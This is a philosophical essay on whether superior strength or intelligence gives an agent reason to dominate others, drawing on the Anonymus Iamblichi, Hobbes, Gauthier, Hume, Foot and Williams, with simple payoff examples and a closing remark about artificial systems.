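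In Book 7, Plato comes close to admitting the difficulty. The philosophers of the ideal city would rather go on studying, but Socrates says they must take turns at governing. Glaucon asks whether this wrongs them by making them live a worse life when they could live a better one (519d). Socrates answers that the law is meant to make the whole city happy, and that the philosophers owe the city for their education. He says they will agree because they are just people and the demand is just (520e). If Glaucon is right that governing makes their lives worse, then even in Plato's best city people are sometimes worse off for acting justly.

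## Does greater strength or intelligence give a reason to dominate?

Plato's philosophers agree to take their turn at governing because they owe the city for their education. A man who owed nobody anything and needed no one's help would not have that motive. Part of Socrates' case against Thrasymachus also relies on people needing one another, since thieves in a gang have to be fair among themselves only because none of them can rob as well alone. One way to test a reply to the doctrine of the stronger is therefore to imagine someone far stronger or cleverer than everyone else and ask whether the reply still gives him a reason not to dominate the others.

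### The man of adamant

The Anonymus Iamblichi, an unknown writer who held that human nature binds people to law, tried this around 400 BC. His modern name means "Iamblichus' unnamed author", because the philosopher Iamblichus copied long extracts from his treatise about seven centuries later without naming him. The German scholar Friedrich Blass identified the extracts in 1889, and Cambridge published a new edition, Sørensen's *‘Anonymus Iamblichi’*, in 2025.

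The writer opposes people who think that the power to take more than one's share is excellence and that obeying the laws is cowardice. Horky (2020), in *Anonymus Iamblichi, On Excellence (Peri Aretēs)*, compares this view with Callicles' speech. If the usual date is right, the treatise is older than the *Gorgias*, so the view was probably current before Plato gave it to Callicles. In the translation by Wolfsdorf (2021), in *The Anonymus Iamblichi*, the reply runs roughly as follows:

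1. Human beings cannot live alone, so necessity brought them together.
2. They cannot live together without law, because lawlessness would cost them more than living alone.
3. So law and justice rule among human beings, and nature itself binds people to them.

Callicles thinks law restrains nature, whereas this writer thinks human nature makes law necessary. But the argument shows only that people in general need law. An exceptional man might do well by letting others obey the law while he takes what he likes.

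The writer imagines a man who cannot be wounded, never falls ill or suffers, and is as hard in body and soul as adamant, the unbreakable metal of Greek legend. The writer argues that even this man could not live by greed and go unpunished. Everyone else would become his enemy out of respect for the law, and the multitude would overcome him by skill or by force. He could be safe only by using his strength to support law and justice.

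The Anonymus Iamblichi, an unknown Greek writer, argues that even a man who could not be wounded would be defeated if the many united against him in support of the law. Sørensen (2021), in *On the Political Outlook of the 'Anonymus Iamblichi'*, reports that many commentators find this unconvincing, because the man was supposed to be invincible. The objection is fair if nothing at all can stop him, but a man whom nobody can wound may still lose. In Greek legend, no weapon could pierce the skin of the warrior Caeneus, so the centaurs defeated him by burying him under tree trunks.

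A more serious difficulty is that the reply depends on what everyone else does. The writer says that a tyrant, who is flesh and blood, could never take law and justice away from a whole people, and that he gains power only when the people have already abandoned both. Sørensen compares a speech in which the orator Demosthenes tells an Athenian jury that laws are only written letters, and that they are strong only if citizens help anyone who is wronged. So the man of adamant has good reason to obey where citizens stand together, and much less where they are divided. Nobody came to help Melos, so the Athenians had no multitude to fear there.

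The treatise also contains a better argument, which does not depend on the crowd winning a fight. The writer says that where people respect the law, they trust one another and money circulates, so even a little is enough. Where they do not, they hoard money, and it becomes scarce even if there is a lot of it. If an invulnerable man robs his neighbours, they will soon hide their silver and stop lending, and there will be less for him to take. This gives a reason for restraint to anyone who wants what other people produce, however strong he is, but not to someone who can make everything he wants for himself.

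### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that no human being is much stronger than the rest. Some people are plainly stronger or quicker-witted than others, but the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. On intelligence, he says that almost everyone thinks himself wiser than most people, and jokes that there is no better sign of an equal distribution than that everybody is content with his share.

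Hobbes's joke proves only that people are equally pleased with themselves, but that is enough for his argument. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he says that even if nature has made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone who wants peace must accept those terms. He says that a person who demands rights he would refuse to others is guilty of what the Greeks called *pleonexia*. This answers Callicles without disputing who is superior, because even a man who deserves more than his neighbours would be unwise to insist on it if they can keep fighting until he gives up the demand.

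Hobbes also describes a reason to dominate that does not depend on being superior. Where no government protects people, he says, the most reasonable way for anyone to be safe is to master as many others as he can, by force or trickery, until nobody left can endanger him. The Athenians gave fear as one of their motives for keeping an empire. But this reason weakens as an agent grows stronger, and someone nobody could harm would not have it at all.

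In the same chapter, Hobbes replies to a character he calls the Foole, who "hath said in his heart, there is no such thing as justice". The line adapts a psalm in which the fool denies God, as Springborg (2010) notes in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*. The Foole admits that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking them may count as injustice. He asks whether it might still be reasonable to break one when doing so benefits him, especially if he would gain something, such as a kingdom, that might let him disregard other people's power. Like the Wrong Argument in the *Clouds*, he can cite the king of the gods, who overthrew his own father.

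Hobbes answers that we should judge a choice by what the chooser could foresee, so a man who does something likely to destroy him has not acted wisely just because he was lucky. He then argues that nobody can defend himself without allies. If a man thinks it reasonable to cheat the people who help him, they will admit him to their alliance, or keep him in it, only by mistake, and he cannot count on their mistakes. A rebel who tries to seize a throne is unlikely to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him.

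This argument is strong against a man who cheats openly but weaker against one who cheats secretly, because he can sometimes predict what others will miss. A treasurer who knows that the auditors check one account in fifty can count on their missing most of what he does. The argument fails against someone who needs no allies, as Hobbes seems to have realized. In chapter 31 he says that God has the right to rule because his power is irresistible, and that if any man had possessed such power, there would have been no reason why he should not rule as he saw fit. Hobbes comes close here to agreeing with Callicles about a being of that kind.

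### Gauthier on keeping agreements

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to give the Foole a better answer. He compares two kinds of people. A "straightforward maximizer" keeps an agreement only if doing so is best for him when the moment comes. A "constrained maximizer" keeps fair agreements with people he expects to do the same, even when he could gain by cheating. If everyone could see what kind of person he was dealing with, nobody would make agreements with straightforward maximizers, who would then miss the benefits of cooperation. Gauthier thinks people are in fact "translucent", meaning others can judge their character better than by guessing but not with certainty.

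Some simple numbers show why this matters. Suppose that two strangers get 1 each if they do not cooperate and 2 each if they both do. If one cheats the other, the cheat gets 3 and his victim gets 0. Half the population are constrained maximizers. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that a cheat succeeds in fooling one of them. On average,

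- a constrained maximizer gets 1 + ½*p* − ½*q*;
- a straightforward maximizer gets 1 + *q*.

The constrained maximizer does better than the cheat if *p* is more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, he gets 1.3 and the cheat gets 1.2. If cheats become a little harder to detect and *q* rises to 0.3, he gets 1.25 and the cheat gets 1.3.

Greater intelligence can weaken Gauthier's argument, because someone much better than others at hiding his intentions can cheat them more often. Critics such as Derek Parfit have also objected that it can be rational to become a person who keeps his word, even if this leads him to act irrationally. But Gauthier's view has a clear advantage over Hobbes's, since it can explain why a sensible person would not even look for chances to cheat.

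Gauthier accepts that his argument does not cover everyone. Among unequals, he says, one party may benefit most by coercing the other and "would have no reason to refrain". We may condemn this, but he thinks a morality grounded in reason covers only those who can benefit one another.

### Where the advice changes

An invented example shows how much the cooperation arguments depend on resistance. A strong city can gain 40 a year by trading with a weaker town on fair terms. If it subdues the town instead, it collects 70 a year in tribute but has to pay for a garrison and repair the damage that rebels do.

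| | Resistance costs the city 50 | Resistance costs the city 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade fairly | 40 | 40 |
| Subdue the town | 70 − 50 = 20 | 70 − 10 = 60 |

The tribute exceeds the gains from trade by 30, so a selfish city should conquer if it would lose less than that to resistance and trade if it would lose more. The Anonymus and Hobbes argue that resistance usually does more damage than the strong expect, while Gauthier argues that fair dealing is worth more than it seems. These arguments all weaken as the strong grow stronger, and at some point they may fail.

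A more intelligent city might not reach that point sooner. It would probably find cheaper ways to control the town by force, but it might also find better ways to deal with the town. For example, if a new kind of ship raised the gains from fair trade to 65, trading would be better than conquering even in the second column.

A dominant city also has to guess how long its advantage will last. Xenophon writes that when news reached Athens in 405 BC that Sparta had destroyed its fleet, the citizens wept all night because they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others (*Hellenica* 2.2.3). Corinth and Thebes urged Sparta to destroy Athens, but the Spartans refused, saying that they would not enslave a city that had served Greece well in its greatest danger. The envoys at Melos had said that Athens would take its chances if its empire fell. When it did fall, Athens survived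 partly because the Spartans did not use all the power they had over it.

Now suppose the city does not need the town, so that trade with it is worth 2 and its tribute 5, while holding it down still costs 10. The city would lose 5 by subduing the town, so it should trade a little or leave the town alone. Someone who needs nothing from others has less reason to rule them as well as less reason to deal fairly with them.

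An important exception is an agent who has no use for people but wants what they own. The Athenians who settled on Melos after the siege could use the land without its people. Such an agent may be the greatest danger to the weak, because they cannot bargain with their labour or their friendship.

### Hume on creatures who cannot resist

In section 3 of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would not, strictly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them, and they could have no property that we had to respect. Hume believes justice exists because it is useful, and that it is useful only among beings who are roughly equal.

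Hume's view resembles the envoys' claim to the Melians that justice applies only between parties equally able to compel each other, but Hume adds a duty of gentleness. This duty covers even people who cannot hit back, though it depends on the strong having kind feelings. It also gives the weak less than justice would, since a kind master can still sell their houses.

Hume also saw how easily people mistake others for creatures of this sort. He says that the great superiority of Europeans over the peoples of America tempted them to treat those peoples in this way, and that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. But the peoples of America could certainly resist, and Europeans both fought and made treaties with them. The strong have an interest in believing that the weak cannot resist, so they should distrust that belief.

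### Wanting more is a premise

Plato's main argument does not depend on equality. If injustice disorders the soul of the person who commits it, it harms the man of adamant as much as anyone, and perhaps more, because nobody can stop him from satisfying his worst desires. The last section gave reasons to doubt that every unjust soul is disordered. These doubts are stronger for an exceptional agent, because Plato describes the soul as having parts that can conflict, and a being with a single steady aim might have no such conflict. Plato would then have to show that the aim itself was bad.

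But the doctrine of the stronger has a gap of its own, which is easier to see once it is set out as an argument:

1. This agent can dominate others at little cost.
2. He wants what he would gain by dominating them more than anything he would lose.
3. So he has reason to dominate them.

Strength makes the first premise true, and intelligence helps him know it, but neither has anything to do with the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Thrasymachus reasons cleverly, but only as a means to money and victory. A clever man who wanted only to finish a geometry proof would be just as rational and would have no use for tribute.

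A defender of the strong could reply that power is useful for almost any purpose, so even the geometer has reason to seek it. Hobbes says something like this in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, where he attributes to everyone a restless desire for "power after power", because nobody can be sure of keeping what he has without getting more. This is the best argument that a capable agent will tend to dominate, since it assumes almost nothing about what the agent wants. But the geometer needs only enough power to keep thieves away from his house, and ruling his neighbours would take up the time he wants for geometry. If people will help him willingly, he can also get much of what power would give him without subduing anyone.

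In the example, the city cared only about its own gains. Suppose that fair trade also benefits the town by 40 a year, while conquest costs the town 80, and that the city gives the town's gains and losses a quarter of the weight of its own. When resistance costs only 10, fair trade is worth 40 + 10 = 50 to the city, and conquest is worth 60 − 20 = 40. Any weight above one sixth is enough to make trade the better choice. The choice changes because the city now cares a little about the town, even though the town is no stronger and the city reasons no better or worse than before.

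Hume, whose objection to deriving "ought" from "is" also applies to Callicles, thought that reason alone could not require the city to care. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he says that reason serves the passions and cannot by itself move anyone to act. We use it to learn what is true and how to get what we want, and a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If he is right, reason neither requires the strong to want more nor forbids it. Many philosophers, including Immanuel Kant, have disagreed with him, but even they rarely hold that reason requires anyone to dominate.

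### The sensible knave

Hume ends the *Enquiry* with the "sensible knave," who is harder to answer than the Foole. The knave agrees that honesty is generally the best policy, but he cheats on the rare occasions when he can gain a good deal without noticeably damaging society. A servant who reasoned this way would keep a purse he found on an empty road if he knew nobody else had seen it. The knave does not want a kingdom, so Hobbes's warning about the risks of rebellion does not apply to him.

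Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be difficult to find one that convinces him. He still objects that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation often give in to a strong temptation and lose everyone's trust. He adds that an honest man has peace of mind and can look back on his own conduct with satisfaction, which Hume thinks is worth far more than the "worthless toys" a knave gains.

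The warning about temptation works against most knaves, but an unusually intelligent one with good self-control has less to fear. The second point does not depend on strength or on the chance of getting caught, so it could move even a man with Gyges' ring, but only if he would feel ashamed of himself. Hume acknowledges that a man whose heart does not rebel against the knave's maxims has lost a considerable motive to virtue.

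### Should we answer in terms of self-interest?

The knave wants to know what he would gain by being honest. Prichard would have refused to answer, because he thought it a mistake to justify duty by its benefits. He argues that if we prove to someone that keeping his promises benefits him, we make him want to keep them, but we do not show him that he ought to. According to Anderson, Prichard developed this criticism in a 1928 lecture, "Duty and Interest", and Lesley Brown, after considering many replies on behalf of the Greeks, concedes that Prichard's main claim has some merit.

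An advantage of Prichard's view is that a duty does not depend on benefit to the agent, so it does not weaken when the agent grows stronger. On this view, the Athenians were as obliged to spare the Melians as to spare a city that could fight back. Prichard would say only that someone who does not recognize the duty needs to look at the case more carefully, and that argument cannot take the place of doing so.

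The British philosopher Philippa Foot changed her mind about this more than once. In "Moral Beliefs" (1958) she accepted Thrasymachus' terms and argued that if justice does not benefit the just man, then people who recommend it as a virtue are committing a fraud. She thought it does benefit him, because a person needs justice in his dealings with others much as he needs his hands and eyes, and a man who only pretended to be just would have to watch himself constantly. She acknowledged that the case would be different if we could handle other people like household objects or beat them into reliable obedience like donkeys, as the man of adamant might well be able to do.

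In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Philippa Foot gave up trying to show that everyone has a reason to be moral. She argued that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to follow its rules is guilty of villainy but not of inconsistency. People who care about justice can serve it as volunteers serve in an army, without believing that reason requires them to. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she changed her view again and argued that a human being who does not count other people's claims as reasons is reasoning badly, because human beings cannot live well without virtues such as justice. This argument would condemn even a secure human tyrant, since it depends on what human beings need as a kind. Its implications are less clear for a nonhuman being whose kind did not live together.

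In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams asks what an answer to the immoralist is supposed to do. He imagines a professor who has a justification of morality ready when violent men break down his door, but they will not stop to listen. Williams concludes that a justification of ethical life is mainly for people who already live it, and helps them continue with confidence. Likewise, a sound argument would not have saved Melos. But the Athenian assembly did sometimes listen to arguments. It voted to kill the men of Mytilene, then changed its mind the next day after Diodotus argued from Athens' own interest. Arguments that appeal to self-interest can protect the weak, even if they do not explain why killing them would be wrong.

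In an earlier book, *Morality* (1972), Williams describes an "amoralist" who cares nothing for moral considerations. Such a man cannot consistently complain when others treat him badly, or think himself splendid compared with the timid majority. Callicles does both kinds of thing when he resents what the many do to the strong and admires the man who breaks free. Williams also says that if the amoralist cares about anybody at all, as a gangster may care for his mother, he already knows what it is to do something because another person needs it. He could learn to feel this for more people, which would extend his concern for others in a way that an argument from self-interest does not.

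### What a more capable reasoner would accept

Some philosophers think that consistency alone requires more than Williams allows. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value his own freedom and well-being, because he cannot achieve anything without them. Such a person must therefore claim a right to them, and since he claims it only because he is an agent, he must grant the same right to every other agent. If the argument worked, it would bind the strong and the weak alike, and a better reasoner would see this more clearly.

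Williams rejects the step from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. A conqueror may want nobody to interfere with him, and act to prevent it, without thinking it wrong to interfere. Williams seems right. Gewirth's argument works against someone who says others ought to obey him, but a conqueror need not make any claim about what others ought to do.

Someone who dominates others without claiming a right to do so may be perfectly consistent, but he has no grounds to blame them for resisting, the way the Athenian envoys blamed the Melians. If he does claim a right, and bases it on his strength, he must admit that anyone stronger would have the same right over him. He could accept this calmly if he were certain that he would always be the strongest, but a good reasoner would ask what grounds he had for that certainty.

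A strong ruler would have no reason to treat his own success as evidence that he deserved it. On Hume's view, he would make no mistake in reasoning by leaving a weaker town alone, or by crushing it if he had judged his own losses correctly and cared about nothing he destroyed.

The same question arises about machines. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an artificial system would have an ethics of its own if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. On Hume's view, two such systems could reason equally well and still treat weaker beings quite differently, because they began by caring about different things.
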